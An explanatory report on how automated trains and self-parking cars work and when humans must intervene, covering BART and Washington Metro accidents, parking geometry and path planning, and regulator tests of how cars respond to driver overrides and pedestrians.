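It could not detect people on foot either. On October 19, 2013, during a strike, a BART train killed two track workers who were inspecting a dip in the track between the Walnut Creek and Pleasant Hill stations. One was a BART manager and the other a contractor. The train carried no passengers and was running in automatic mode, according to Occupational Health & Safety. BART was using it partly to train managers as substitute operators. A student was at the controls, with a trainer and a second student on board,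 according to NTSB (2013).

KTVU's *BART responds to NTSB report on accident that killed 2 workers* gives the timing from the NTSB's final report. The train reached 68 mph within 28 seconds of leaving Walnut Creek. The student then shouted and repeatedly hit the emergency stop button, but the train struck the men 4.7 seconds later.

That was far too late to stop the train. If the emergency brake took effect at once and slowed the train at 1.5 m/s², the train would have covered about 126 m in those 4.7 seconds and still been going 52 mph when it hit the men. It would have needed about 308 m to stop, so the student would have had to press the button some six seconds earlier. The men were then more than 300 m away, and he may not have been able to see them or tell that they were on his track. A more experienced operator might have pressed it a second or two sooner, but that would not have been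 enough.

Switching the train to manual would not have helped much by itself, since an operator driving at 68 mph would have had the same distance in which to stop. Slowing the train would have helped, because at 27 mph, BART's later limit near track workers, the same brake stops a train in about 49 m. The student evidently saw the men from more than twice that distance.

The men had a similar problem keeping their own lookout. BART had earlier required workers under simple approval, who had to look out for themselves, to notice a train soon enough to reach a safe place 15 seconds before it could arrive at top speed. A train at 80 mph covers 536 m in 15 seconds, and the workers also needed time to get clear, so they were supposed to notice it from more than half a kilometre away while measuring a defect in the track.

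The control center knew that people were on that part of the track, but under simple approval the train was not slowed. NTSB's *Railroad Accident Brief* (2015) names BART's use of simple approval as the probable cause, rather than the student or the automatic mode. This seems right, because the student was the last safeguard and could do little by the time he was able to act.

Two months after the accident, the NTSB urged federal regulators to require a second form of protection for track workers on every transit system, such as warning devices, positive train control or shunting. Shunting means connecting the two rails with a conductor so that the track circuit registers the block as occupied. The automation would then stop trains before they reached the workers, without relying on anyone's eyesight. Washington Metro trains had killed track workers in two accidents in 2006, and the NTSB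 had been asking for better protection there since 2008.

BART banned simple approval permanently. Under the rules BART described in 2015, trains stop if a worker is within six feet of the track. The train may proceed only after the worker tells the control center that the track is clear and the control center tells the train's operator. This delays the train each time, but if somebody makes no decision, the train now waits instead of continuing as it did before.

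### Washington's fifteen years of manual driving

Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with automatic train operation (ATO). On June 22, 2009, a train running automatically near Fort Totten station hit the back of a stopped train, killing nine people. The track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, a rare and dangerous fault that makes occupied track appear empty.

Metro then had its operators drive by hand, although automatic driving hadn't caused the crash. Tiffani Jenkins, who was in charge of Metro's signalling, said in WTOP's *How do Metro trains transition from manual to automatic modes?* that the protection system had failed, not the mode of operation. If ATP fails to detect the train ahead, it gives the same wrong limit to ATO and to an operator driving by hand.

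Manual driving was a weak remedy for the track circuit fault that killed nine people in the 2009 collision, because drivers often can't keep fast trains apart by sight. It might still have seemed prudent at the time, since Metro couldn't immediately be sure how many other track circuits might fail to detect a train, and a driver has to look ahead, whereas someone supervising ATO may not. Finding bad track circuits before they cause a crash is a better remedy. By 2024, Metro was reviewing every reported track circuit problem several times a day and using a tool intended to prevent the same fault.

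Metro switched to manual driving in response to one crash and kept it for about fifteen years. Jenkins told WTOP that Metro had tried several times to bring ATO back, but that it took a lot of training, testing and work on equipment. By the end, most of Metro's operators had never worked with automatic trains and had to be taught. An operator who has only driven by hand has to learn when to leave the controls alone, and what a normal automatic approach to a station looks like, to recognise an abnormal one.

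Manual driving also brought risks. On September 10, 2023, an Orange Line operator drove a train through stations too fast and without stopping properly. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *W 0305 Train Operator Removed for Fatigue Drug and Alcohol* (2024) lists causes including the operator's fatigue and intoxication, poor checks of whether operators were fit for work, and staff's failure to act on data available to the control center. As at West Portal in 2009, people away from the train could have noticed that the operator was breaking the rules, but either didn't look or didn't respond.

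ATO would probably have stopped that train at its platforms, but the operator would still have been unfit to close the doors safely or watch for someone on the track. The incident is therefore weaker evidence for automatic driving than it first appears. It also shows that such an incident can happen, but not that it happens more often under manual driving.

Metro began returning to automatic operation on the Red Line in December 2024. It had already brought back automatic door opening, which is 10 to 15 seconds faster at each stop than opening the doors by hand, according to *Metro and Automatic Train Operation (ATO)* by WMATA, the authority that runs Metro. This would save three to five minutes over 20 stops. The doors open only when the train is properly lined up with the platform, and the operator still closes them after looking out of the cab window.

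Before the restart, the automatic doors had reached 88 percent reliability, above the goal of 80 percent. If that figure is the share of stops at which the doors opened by themselves, operators still had to open them manually at about one stop in eight. That would be a lot of manual work by the standards of train control, but a door that stays shut is a safe failure, and the operator can deal with it while the train is stopped.

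While seeking permission to restart, Metro also predicted that ATO would give smoother rides and more punctual trains. These benefits concern comfort and timekeeping more than safety. Metro does describe ATO as another layer of safety, which is plausible for errors such as overrunning a platform, but ATO adds no protection against an undetected train.

### When Washington's operators must drive

The Red Line did not return to purely automatic running. Jenkins expected a mix of manual and automatic driving to be normal, and WTOP describes three situations in which operators must take over.

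- The rails are slippery, usually because of the weather. In a demonstration for reporters, the control center warned the operator about this as the train arrived at Silver Spring.
- An error message appears.
- Trains in both directions are sharing one track, which Metro calls single-tracking, for example because the other track is closed.

Slippery rails are a problem because ATO has to start braking before it can detect how well the wheels will grip. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² from 50 mph needs 250 m to stop. If the rails allow only half that rate, it needs 500 m, and a train that started braking at 250 m would pass its stopping point at about 35 mph. Sliding wheels can also make equipment that measures speed from wheel rotation give false readings. An operator who has been warned can slow down early and brake gently. In principle a machine could do the same if someone gave it the right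 braking rate, so the operator's advantage comes more from having the warning than from driving better.

The control center's warning also matters because it makes a takeover less sudden and more like a planned one. The operator at Silver Spring received it at the platform, before the next run. Without it, she might have discovered that the rails were slippery only when the train failed to slow down as it should.

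Operators may also switch to manual because something makes them uneasy. Jenkins said that this was not unsafe, but that operators need permission to go back to automatic. Muni operators, by contrast, need approval to leave automatic mode in the subway. The difference probably comes from what the operator switches off. In Washington, ATP can continue to limit the train's speed while a person drives, so an operator with a mistaken worry loses little by taking over. When a Muni operator cut out the automation at West Portal, the system no longer kept the train away from the one in front.

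## How a self-parking car finds a space and steers into it

Unlike a train, which is guided by rails, a self-parking car has to plan its own path and follow it to within a few centimetres. It first measures the gap and checks whether it will fit, then steers along the planned path and corrects any error with further moves. In the simplest systems, the driver still works the pedals.

### Measuring the gap

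Ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers do much of the measuring. Each one sends out a pulse of sound too high-pitched for people to hear and times the echo. Sound travels at about 343 m/s in air at 20°C, so the echo from a parked car 1.5 m away returns after about 9 thousandths of a second.

To find a space at the kerb, the driver drives slowly past a row of parked cars. A sensor on the side of the car measures perhaps 1 m to the first parked car, then a much longer distance at the gap, and then 1 m again. The distance the wheels roll between the two changes is the length of the gap. If the sensor takes 20 readings a second, the car moves 22 cm between readings at 10 mph and 45 cm at 20 mph, so the measurement is more precise at low speed.

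Sound also spreads out as it travels. If it spreads 20 degrees to each side, a sensor 1 m from the parked cars can pick up an echo from a bumper that is still 36 cm ahead, which makes the gap look shorter than it is. Underestimating the gap is safer than overestimating it, and software can partly correct the error, but the car may reject a space it could have used. Sound is also about 3.5 percent slower at 0°C than at 20°C, so an uncorrected reading of 1 m would be off by 3 or 4 cm.

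Ultrasonic sensors detect objects but not painted lines. Cameras can find the lines of a marked bay, which matters most when there are no parked cars on either side for the ultrasonic sensors to measure.

### Why a car cannot move sideways

To park at the kerb, a car has to end up about 2 m to the side of where it started, but its wheels only roll forwards and backwards. Three numbers describe where a car is on flat ground: its distance along the kerb, its distance from the kerb, and its angle to the kerb, θ. The driver has only two controls, speed and steering. When the middle of the rear axle travels a short distance *s*,

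- the car moves *s* cos θ along the kerb
- it moves *s* sin θ towards or away from the kerb
- its angle changes by *s* tan δ / *l*, where δ is the angle of the front wheels and *l* is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear wheels.

When the car is parallel to the kerb, the angle θ between them is zero, so the car has no sideways movement, wherever the front wheels point. To move sideways, it has to turn at an angle to the kerb, drive towards the space, then turn back until it is parallel again.

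A car can shift sideways by driving back and forth along curves. For example, a car might have a minimum turning radius of 4 m, measured at the middle of the rear axle. If it drives forward 1 m, steering fully left for the first half and fully right for the second, it ends up facing its original direction but about 6 cm further left. If it then reverses 1 m along a similar curve that also takes it left, it ends up level with its starting point and about 12 cm to the side.

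Engineers have also tried to remove the constraint. A 1934 proposal would have raised the car on four jacks with wheels and rolled it sideways into the space, and Volkswagen's 1992 Futura concept car used four-wheel steering. Neither idea reached the market.

### The space needed for one sweep

Blackburn (2009), in *The Geometry of Perfect Parking*, worked out how much longer than the car a space must be for a driver to reverse in with the wheel turned fully and then simply drive straight forward to the middle. Simon Blackburn is a mathematician at Royal Holloway, University of London, and the carmaker Vauxhall paid for the research. According to Times Higher Education's *A serious turn makes a smart fit*, the science writer Simon Singh, who usually criticises formulas written for publicity, defended this one as rigorous. The extra length is

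√((*r*² − *l*²) + (*l* + *k*)² − (√(*r*² − *l*²) − *w*)²) − *l* − *k*

where *r* is half the car's kerb-to-kerb turning circle, *l* is its wheelbase, *k* is how far its front end sticks out beyond the middle of the front wheels, and *w* is the width of the parked car ahead.

The formula needs only Pythagoras's theorem. During the last part of the sweep, every part of the car turns around a single point, which is out in the road and in line with the rear axle. For a car with *r* = 5.5 m, *l* = 2.7 m and *k* = 0.9 m, parking behind a car 1.8 m wide, the steps are:

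1. The rear wheel nearest the kerb is √(5.5² − 2.7²) = 4.79 m from the turning point.
2. The front corner nearest the kerb is 2.7 + 0.9 = 3.6 m ahead of that wheel, so it is √(4.79² + 3.6²) = 5.99 m from the turning point. It swings round on a circle of that radius.
3. This corner must just miss the rear corner of the parked car ahead, which sticks out 1.8 m from the kerb. Measured across the road, that is 4.79 − 1.8 = 2.99 m from the turning point. The circle passes through it at √(5.99² − 2.99²) = 5.19 m ahead of the rear axle.
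4. Once parallel to the kerb, the front of the parking car is 3.6 m ahead of its rear axle. The gap in front of it is therefore 5.19 − 3.6 = 1.59 m.

A car 4.4 m long needs a space of about 6 m. A common rule of thumb for drivers is one and a half car lengths, or 6.6 m here, which leaves about 60 cm for mistakes.

With a smaller turning circle (*r* = 5 m), the same car needs only 1.39 m extra. Parking behind a wider car takes more room, and increasing *w* to 2 m raises the figure to 1.70 m. The parking car's own width does not appear in the formula, though Blackburn notes that it matters on a narrow road or when the driver has to guess where the car's edges are.

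The geometry also gives the best angle of approach. When the two corners pass each other, the car in the example is at about 23 degrees to the kerb. It can reverse straight at that angle and turn the wheel fully just as its front corner clears the car ahead.

This assumes a wide road, a kerb low enough for the car's body to swing over, and a driver willing to pass the other car with no clearance.

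### Fitting into a shorter space

In this model, a car can park in any space longer than itself if the driver makes enough moves. The first sweep takes it only part of the way in, and it then shuffles towards the kerb. Each shuffle brings it closer by roughly *c*²/(4*R*), where *c* is the extra length of the space and *R* is the tightest turning radius at the middle of the rear axle. Halving the extra length cuts the distance gained per shuffle to a quarter.

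The table applies Blackburn's method to the same car, assuming that its rear wheels are 1.5 m apart.

| Extra length of space | Distance still to go after first sweep | Gain from each further move | Further moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | 0 | | 0 |
| 1.4 m | 31 cm | 12 cm | 4 |
| 1.2 m | 60 cm | 9 cm | 8 |
| 1.0 m | 85 cm | 6 cm | 14 |
| 0.8 m | 108 cm | 4 cm | 28 |

The numbers of moves are even because the last one has to be in reverse. If the car made a curved forward move to its final position at the kerb, its front would swing out beyond that position and over the pavement.

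These counts are for a car that straightens up after every move, which makes the calculation easier. A system that leaves the car at an angle between moves may need fewer, but the number still rises quickly as the space gets shorter.

Sensor error and safety margins also take up some of the extra length. If a car must stay 20 cm from the vehicle at each end, and its measurement of the gap could be 10 cm too long, it cannot count on 50 cm of the space. A gap 1.5 m longer than the car therefore leaves 1 m for manoeuvring. Geometry allows a car to park in any space longer than itself, but the practical minimum depends on these margins and on how long the driver and the drivers behind will wait.

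If a carmaker's published minimum space were 1.6 m longer than the car in the example, the car would have enough room to park in one sweep, with no margin. If the minimum were only 0.8 m longer than the car, about half the extra length the formula gives, the system would have to make several moves, and parking would take longer.

When a car drives forwards into a bay at right angles to the road, its rear cuts inside the path of its front, so its side can scrape the neighbouring car even after the front has cleared it. Reversing in makes this easier to avoid, because the rear wheels enter the bay first and the front swings across the aisle, where there is usually more room.

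### Planning the path

Reeds and Shepp (1990), in *Optimal Paths for a Car That Goes Both Forwards and Backwards*, showed that a car on open ground can follow a shortest path between any two positions, facing a given direction at each, by changing between forward and reverse at most twice. They also narrowed the possibilities to at most 68 paths, so a computer can calculate the length of each and choose the shortest. Sussmann and Tang (1991), in *Shortest Paths for the Reeds-Shepp Car*, studied the same problem, in which a shortest path needs at most five pieces, each a straight line or an arc of a circle.

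The car in the table needs up to 28 further moves because the Reeds-Shepp result ignores obstacles. A parking system can start from a Reeds-Shepp path, but it has to check that the car's whole outline stays clear of the kerb and other vehicles throughout. If the path fails this check, the system must search for a longer one.

Hybrid A\* is a common way to search for a path. It tries short forward and backward moves at various steering angles and discards any that would hit something. It then extends the most promising ones, judging each by the distance driven so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. That estimate can be the length of a Reeds-Shepp path. A search may need to calculate many of these lengths, so researchers are still working on faster methods, as in *Accelerated Reeds-Shepp and Under-Specified Reeds-Shepp Algorithms for Mobile Robot Path Planning* (2025).

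### Following the path

The shape of the path depends on the steering angle at each point, not on the car's speed. The equations above contain distance but not time. A steering-only parking system can therefore plan a steering angle for each centimetre of travel and leave the speed to the driver, provided the driver goes slowly enough for the steering motor to keep up.

The example car's front wheels are angled at about 34 degrees in its tightest turn. They can't reach that angle instantly from straight ahead, so the car must either stop while they turn or follow a gentler curve between the straight line and the arc. Stopping takes less space but more time.

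The car estimates its position from how far its wheels have rolled and how they were steered, but small errors add up. If worn tyres are 1 percent smaller than the software assumes, the estimate is 6 cm out after 6 m. The sensors therefore keep measuring the distance to the cars at each end of the space and to the kerb, if they can detect it, and the system uses these measurements to correct the steering. If the car still ends up crooked or too far out, the system adds a move forward and another back.

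### Planners that learn to park

A geometric planner calculates a path from rules that engineers have written. A learned planner is a neural network trained to park, either from examples (imitation learning) or by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). Some learned planners are "end-to-end", meaning that one network turns camera images and other sensor readings directly into a path or control commands.

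One reason for the interest is that hybrid A\* is slow when the space is far away. *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025) explains that systems often save time by replanning less frequently. The car then relies on old information and may fail if something near the space was hidden when the system made the plan. A network that reacts to each new image should be less prone to this problem.

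But a network may plan a path that the car can't drive, because it has to learn how tightly the car can turn, whereas Reeds-Shepp paths have that limit built in. *SunnyParking* (2026) criticises earlier end-to-end planners for treating parking as drawing a line and neglecting how the car moves. These planners make mistakes particularly where the car changes between forward and reverse. There, the direction of travel flips but the car still faces the same way, which a line on a map doesn't show. *SunnyParking* accounts for the car's motion as well as its path, and reports placing these changes of direction much more accurately.

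Tight spaces have also been hard for learned planners. *A Diffusion-Refined Planner with Reinforcement Learning Priors for Confined-Space Parking* (2025) says earlier methods generally had limited success there. Training in simulation may be part of the reason, since *Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios* (2026) finds that earlier reinforcement learning studies used environments that were too simple and lacked realistically tight spaces.

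The best recent result comes from *DriftParking* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a real car parked successfully in 97 percent of attempts across a range of situations. Its network produces the whole path in one step. It starts from a simple baseline between the car and the space and learns only how the path should differ from it, which helps the path end in the right place. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the system's own developers, and the success rate means little unless we know how tight the spaces were. About one attempt in 33 failed, which is probably tolerable only with an attentive driver.

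Other researchers combine the two approaches. In *From Semantic Decisions to Feasible Trajectories* (2026), a language model suggests a few intermediate positions and whether to drive forwards or backwards between them. A conventional algorithm then calculates the exact path and checks the car's full outline against the obstacles, so a poor suggestion should delay parking rather than cause a scrape. This is a little like the division on a railway between automatic train operation (ATO), which drives the train, and automatic train protection (ATP), which limits what ATO can do.

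### What the driver still does

In the mid-1990s, researchers at INRIA, a French research institute, used a small electric Ligier to build one of the first experimental cars that could parallel park itself. Toyota began selling the feature in Japan in 2003 as Intelligent Parking Assist, an option on the Prius. Lexus offered it in 2006, Ford introduced it on Lincoln cars in 2009, and BMW followed in 2010.

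Toyota's 2003 system only steered, and the driver controlled the speed. This works well when the car can park in one movement, but less well when it has to go back and forth many times, because the driver has to stop and change gear at the end of every move. At 2 mph, a driver who brakes half a second late goes 45 cm too far, which is almost half the spare length in a space 1 m longer than the car.

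In later systems, the car also works the accelerator, brakes and gears while the driver watches. It can then start braking at a planned distance from the next car without waiting for the driver to respond to a prompt, which makes short moves with small margins more practical.

Remote parking lets the driver watch from outside while controlling the car with a phone or key. In 2014, BMW demonstrated an i3 that parked on a command from a smartwatch. Remote parking helps most in narrow bays. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 2.4 m bay has only about 30 cm between each side and the edge of the bay, which makes getting out awkward when the bays on either side are full. The driver can get out first and send the car in, but is still responsible for stopping it if someone walks behind it.

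### Driverless valet parking

With valet parking, the driver leaves the car before it parks. BMW Group distinguishes Type 1 systems, in which the car carries all the sensors and computers it needs, from Type 2 systems, in which equipment in the garage guides the car. Type 1 could work in more places, but Type 2 requires less equipment in each car, and its garage sensors can detect objects round corners.

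Bosch and Mercedes-Benz chose Type 2 for the P6 garage at Stuttgart Airport. The driver books a space by phone, leaves the car in a drop-off area and, once everyone is out, starts the process in an app. According to Bosch's *World first*, the system then checks that the route is clear and other technical conditions are met. The driver may walk away only after the app confirms that the garage has taken control.

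Sensors in the garage monitor the car's route and send information to the car, which uses it to steer, accelerate and brake. The car can use ramps to change floors. If the sensors detect an obstacle, the car stops and waits until the route is clear. A stationary car in a garage is fairly safe, so stopping is usually an acceptable response to uncertainty. Later the driver summons the car by phone, and it drives to a pick-up area.

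Another advantage is that nobody has to open a door in the parking space. Dnews' *Αυτόνομη στάθμευση*, a Greek news article, points out that precisely parked cars can stand closer together, so a garage could hold more of them.

The two companies first showed the system to the public in 2017, at the Mercedes-Benz Museum's garage in Stuttgart. In 2019 they received a special permit to run it there without human supervision, but only with development vehicles. Germany passed a law in 2021 that allowed driverless vehicles at SAE level 4, and in November 2022 its motor transport authority approved the airport system for customers' cars. Reuters' *Bosch, Mercedes-Benz to roll out fully-automated parking at Stuttgart Airport* (2022) reported that the approval covered only that garage.

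A year later, Mercedes-Benz (2023) extended the service from three saloon models to the new E-Class and two electric SUVs. An undated Dnews article describes the Stuttgart system as already operating, and Stuttgart Airport lists the P6 car park as open. The service is probably still available, although the garage could be open without its driverless parking running.

The expansion of driverless parking has depended on equipping garages one at a time. In January 2023 Bosch planned to equip 15 more garages in Germany, initially with four driverless spaces each, or 60 in total. That was far short of the "several hundred" garages worldwide that Bosch had spoken of equipping within a few years.

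## When a driver must stop or correct a self-parking car

The driver has to watch a self-parking car and stop it if it is about to hit something, except in a few garages that can park a customer's car with nobody watching it. The driver may also have to take over the parking, because the car sometimes fails to find a suitable space or stops halfway into one.

### How well cars park in an empty space

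*Your car is better at parking than you are* (2015) describes a 2015 test by AAA, the American motoring club. Four drivers parallel parked each of five new cars five times with self-parking and five times without it, or 100 times each way. With self-parking, the cars hit the kerb 81 percent less often, made 47 percent fewer moves, finished 10 percent faster and ended up 37 percent closer to the kerb. Several cars parked in a single move, while drivers parking by hand needed two or three.

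The drivers had a back-up camera when they parked by hand, and they were AAA's own engineers, according to Autoblog's *Drivers are better off letting cars park themselves* (2015). Most people would probably have done worse. But the percentages may come from small counts, since a drop from 16 kerb strikes to 3 would give the 81 percent reduction.

Self-parking cars can also park too close to the kerb, which can scrape wheels and tyres. AAA advises leaving 6 to 8 inches, but some systems left as little as half an inch, according to FleetOwner's *Self-parking technology* (2015). A driver on the far side of the car would struggle to see a gap that small, which makes the mistake hard to correct.

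AAA tested self-parking cars in a space 24 feet (7.3 m) long. That would leave a 4.4 m car 2.9 m to spare, nearly twice what it needs to park in one sweep according to Blackburn's formula. The test therefore showed that self-parking cars can outperform drivers in a roomy space, but not that they can in a tight one. Their advantage may be even greater in a tight space, where parking takes many short moves, but their measurement errors would also matter more.

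Drivers were reluctant to use self-parking. In AAA's survey, nearly 80 percent were confident in their own parallel parking, and 72 percent said they wouldn't trust a car to park itself. *Self-parking tech vs. drivers* (Korosec, 2015) also cites a J.D. Power survey in which 39 percent of consumers did not want automatic parking in their next car, but 82 percent wanted parking assistance that left them in control.

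This reluctance may be partly overconfidence, but it's also somewhat reasonable, because the driver still has to watch the car and so doesn't save much effort. If parking takes 30 seconds, AAA's 10 percent saving is 3 seconds.

Self-parking may still make parking more pleasant. Reimer, Mehler and Coughlin (2016), in *Reductions in Self-Reported Stress and Anticipatory Heart Rate with the Use of a Semi-Automated Parallel Parking System*, trained 42 drivers to use a system that steered while they worked the pedals. The drivers' heart rates were lower as they approached a space when they knew the car would steer, and they reported less stress afterwards. They also used their turn signals less, which suggests that drivers who hand over one task may start to neglect others they still have to do.

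It is less clear whether drivers who rely on self-parking get worse at parking by hand. They get less practice, and they still need the skill whenever the car can't park itself. In the track tests described next, the cars failed to find the space in 19 of 185 trials, or about one in ten.

### What the steering wheel and pedals do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, tried out a draft test for self-parking cars on a track in Ohio. *Active Park Assist Draft Test Procedure Validation* (Fogle, Arquette and Forkenbrock, 2021) reports the results for a 2017 BMW 540i, a 2017 Tesla Model S and a 2018 Cadillac CT6. The tests cover what happens when the driver intervenes, which AAA's comparison did not. The cars are now old, and their makers may have changed how later models respond.

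Each car was tested five times in each of 13 scenarios. Two scenarios involved only parking, in a space parallel to the road or at right angles to it. In three, a pedestrian dummy moved into the space, and in two, another car blocked the way. In the other six, the driver overrode the system.

In NHTSA's tests, the cars met all the criteria in only 6 of the 30 parking-only trials. This does not necessarily contradict AAA's findings, because AAA compared cars with people, while NHTSA compared them with a fixed standard. For example, a car parking parallel to the road had to finish with its tyres within 12 inches of a painted line. The BMW, which had no kerb to detect, missed this mark by about a foot every time but otherwise parked acceptably. The Tesla would not parallel park without a kerb, so the testers added one, and the car then passed four times out of five.

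NHTSA's parallel parking space was no tighter than AAA's. The parked cars at each end were about 7.5 m apart, judging by the length of each test car and the gaps left around it.

In the override trials, the driver waited until the car first turned its wheels clockwise, then within half a second turned the steering wheel or pressed a pedal. To pass, the car had to stop and end the parking manoeuvre. Turning the steering wheel did this in all 30 trials, but the pedals had different effects in each car.

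NHTSA also tested a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E300, but ran each scenario only once. The table includes these results from *Draft Research Test Procedure Performability Assessment for Five ADAS Variants* (Arquette, Davis and colleagues, 2021).

| Car | Turning the wheel | Pressing the accelerator | Pressing the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 540i | Car stops, parking ends | Car stops, parking ends | Car stops, parking stays on hold until it times out |
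| Tesla Model S | Car stops, parking ends | Car speeds up, driver has full control | Car stops, parking ends |
| Cadillac CT6 | Car stops, parking ends | No effect, parking continues | Car stops, parking stays on hold |
| Mercedes E300 | Parking ends, but car keeps reversing | No effect, parking continues | Car stops, parking stays on hold until it times out |

The BMW and the Tesla each passed 20 of their 30 override trials, and the Cadillac passed 10. In three of the BMW's ten failures, the car never found the space, so the driver had nothing to override. More importantly, a car that failed the brake test still stopped, but it only paused the parking manoeuvre.

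The difference matters when the driver releases the brake. Suppose she brakes because a child has run behind the car, then releases the pedal once the child has run off. In the Tesla, automated parking has ended and she is driving. In the BMW or the Cadillac, the manoeuvre may only be paused, and the car could start moving again while she thinks she is in control. The drivers in NHTSA's trials kept the brake pressed, so the trials don't show exactly what would happen, but a driver who doesn't know whether braking ends the manoeuvre or pauses it could easily be surprised.

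Each of the three responses to the accelerator has some merit. A driver trying to avoid an approaching lorry needs the car to speed up, as the Tesla did. A driver who panics and presses the accelerator by mistake is better off in the BMW, which stopped, or the Cadillac, which did not respond. NHTSA's draft treated stopping as the only correct response. Stopping is usually sensible in a car park, but less so when it leaves the car at an angle across a traffic lane.

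The Mercedes's response to steering seems the most worrying. A driver who grabs the wheel to stop the car would end the parking manoeuvre, but the car would still be rolling backwards, and her foot might not be on the brake. The car kept rolling in both trials in which the driver turned the wheel, so this was probably how the system worked rather than a chance fault. The other three cars' perfect steering scores are therefore not a safe guide to cars in general.

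Car makers must also decide how much effort an override should take. NHTSA's draft allowed a car to require up to 27 newton metres of torque on the steering wheel, roughly what a 14 kg weight would produce hanging from the rim of a wheel 38 cm across. A high threshold prevents a hand resting on the wheel from accidentally cancelling the manoeuvre, but makes a deliberate override harder. For the pedals, the draft limited the threshold to 5 percent of full travel.

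Pressing the brake stopped all four cars, so it is the best first response, as long as the driver holds the pedal down until the display shows that parking has ended or she has put the car in park.

### When someone walks into the space

For the pedestrian trials, NHTSA used a dummy the size of an average man, standing on a low moving platform. The dummy set off within a second of the car starting to reverse, reached walking pace, and stopped about halfway into the space. In the parallel parking trials, the dummy's movement took about one and a half seconds. The driver didn't brake to protect the dummy, so these trials tested the car alone.

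| Car | Trials | Space not found | Dummy avoided | Dummy hit | Met all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 540i | 15 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Tesla Model S | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cadillac CT6 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Mercedes E300 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The Tesla has fewer trials because the testers put the dummy in the wrong place for the parallel ones and left those results out.

The number of passes is a poor measure of danger in these trials. The Tesla passed none of its trials but didn't touch the dummy. In two trials it did not find the space. In three it parked in front of the dummy with its front end sticking out into the lane, without alerting the driver that it couldn't finish. The BMW did the same in five trials. Other drivers might have to swerve around a car in that position, but its own driver can move it manually.

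The Cadillac's failures were worse. In the five trials in which the dummy entered the front part of a parallel space, the Cadillac failed twice to find the space and hit the dummy in the other three. The BMW touched the dummy's hand in one of these trials and came within 2 cm of it in two others. When the dummy entered the rear part, neither car hit it.

A likely reason is that the front of the car swings sideways into a parallel space, so bumper sensors aimed forwards and backwards may detect an object beside the front corner late or not at all. The driver may also miss it, since she is probably looking behind her or at the back-up camera display. To catch this mistake, she has to check the front corner on the kerb side as the car swings in.

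The Mercedes hit the dummy at only 0.2 mph while reversing into a space at right angles to the road. It then pulled forward and continued the maneuver for about two minutes before canceling it. Contact at that speed might not injure a healthy adult, but a driver needs to stop a car that continues parking after hitting someone.

All the cars were better at avoiding other vehicles. In 30 trials, the BMW, the Tesla and the Cadillac never hit a dummy car that had pulled up behind them and blocked the way. In six of its ten trials, the Tesla did not start parking until the way was clear. The Cadillac usually began reversing and then stopped, in one trial only 9 cm from the other vehicle.

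Such a late stop avoids a collision but makes the driver's job harder. At 1 mph, a car covers the last 9 cm in 0.2 seconds, so a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has no time to react if it doesn't. To prevent a collision, she has to brake earlier than the car normally would, which means interrupting many manoeuvres that would have ended safely. The BART operator at Fremont in 1972 had much the same problem.

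None of these trials compared the cars with people parking by hand, and drivers also hit pedestrians while reversing. The results show that a self-parking car can fail to detect a person, but they don't show whether it does so more often than a driver would.

### What newer tests have found

Newer cars need less help from the driver, but the driver still has to watch. The German motoring club ADAC tested several parking systems in 2021, and the BMW 5 Series and the Mercedes S-Class did best at parking by themselves (Auto-Medienportal, 2021). Their drivers only had to confirm the space once, while the driver of NHTSA's 2017 BMW, an earlier 5 Series, had to switch on the turn signal, press a button and release the brake. However, ADAC found that some systems did not reliably detect metal poles or high kerbs, and concluded that drivers must supervise every system throughout parking.

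Most of the other recent tests concern automatic emergency braking in reverse, a separate feature that brakes when the car is about to hit something, whether the driver or the car is steering. Its detection problem is similar to a parking system's, and it might serve as a backup for one, but a good result for either doesn't guarantee a good result for the other.

AAA (2024) tested the feature on four popular 2023 models. Each car backed out of a parking space into the path of another vehicle, with a large parked vehicle blocking the view. The brakes came on in 26 of 40 runs. This was a hard test, because a person's view would have been blocked too, but a feature that fails to brake in about a third of such cases gives drivers little reason to look away.

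ADAC's 2025 comparison was more encouraging. Auto-Medienportal (2025) reports that some systems already on sale gave a high level of protection at reasonable cost, but results varied by type of obstacle. The BYD Seal, an electric car, braked in time for pedestrians and cyclists crossing behind it but ran into stationary objects. A driver who had seen it stop for a pedestrian might reasonably but wrongly expect it to stop for a post.

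Safety ratings have started to cover some of this. Euro NCAP (2025), the European programme that rates new vehicles, has a test in which a van reverses towards an adult or child dummy. In the US, NHTSA (2025) lists four driver-assistance technologies that it added to its ratings in December 2024. They include automatic braking for pedestrians but not parking assistance, so a buyer can't use those additions to find out what a car's brake pedal does during a parking manoeuvre.

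### Holding a button to keep the car moving

A driver standing outside the car can't reach the brake pedal, so UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, requires her to keep operating the remote control, typically by holding a button, while the car parks. If she lets go, the car must stop immediately. It must also stop if the signal fails or if she goes out of range, which the regulation limits to 6 m. The US does not apply UN vehicle regulations, but some cars sold there work in a similar way.

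A machine with an emergency stop button runs until somebody presses the button, so it keeps running if the person faints, walks away or can't find it. Pressing the button also fails if its connection to the machine is broken, unless the machine is designed to stop when the connection is lost. A car that moves only while the driver holds a button down stops in all of these cases. It also stops unnecessarily when a thumb occasionally slips, which hardly matters in a car park but would be dangerous on a motorway.

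A driver could easily mix up whether releasing a control stops the car or lets it move. During the two suspended manoeuvres in NHTSA's tests, the drivers of the BMW and the Cadillac had to hold the brake to keep the car still, and releasing it might have let the car move. With a remote control, the driver has to hold a button to keep the car moving, and releasing it stops the car.

A held button still shows only that something is pressing it, not that the person is paying attention. People can keep a thumb on a phone while looking at something else, and the Muni operator who blacked out at West Portal in 2009 evidently did so with his power lever fully forward. The handheld controls of industrial robots often have a three-position switch that stops the robot if the person either lets go or squeezes hard in a panic, but this switch can't detect inattention either.

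The button also doesn't give the driver more time. She still has to notice the danger and react, although letting go of the button may be slightly quicker than reaching for another control.

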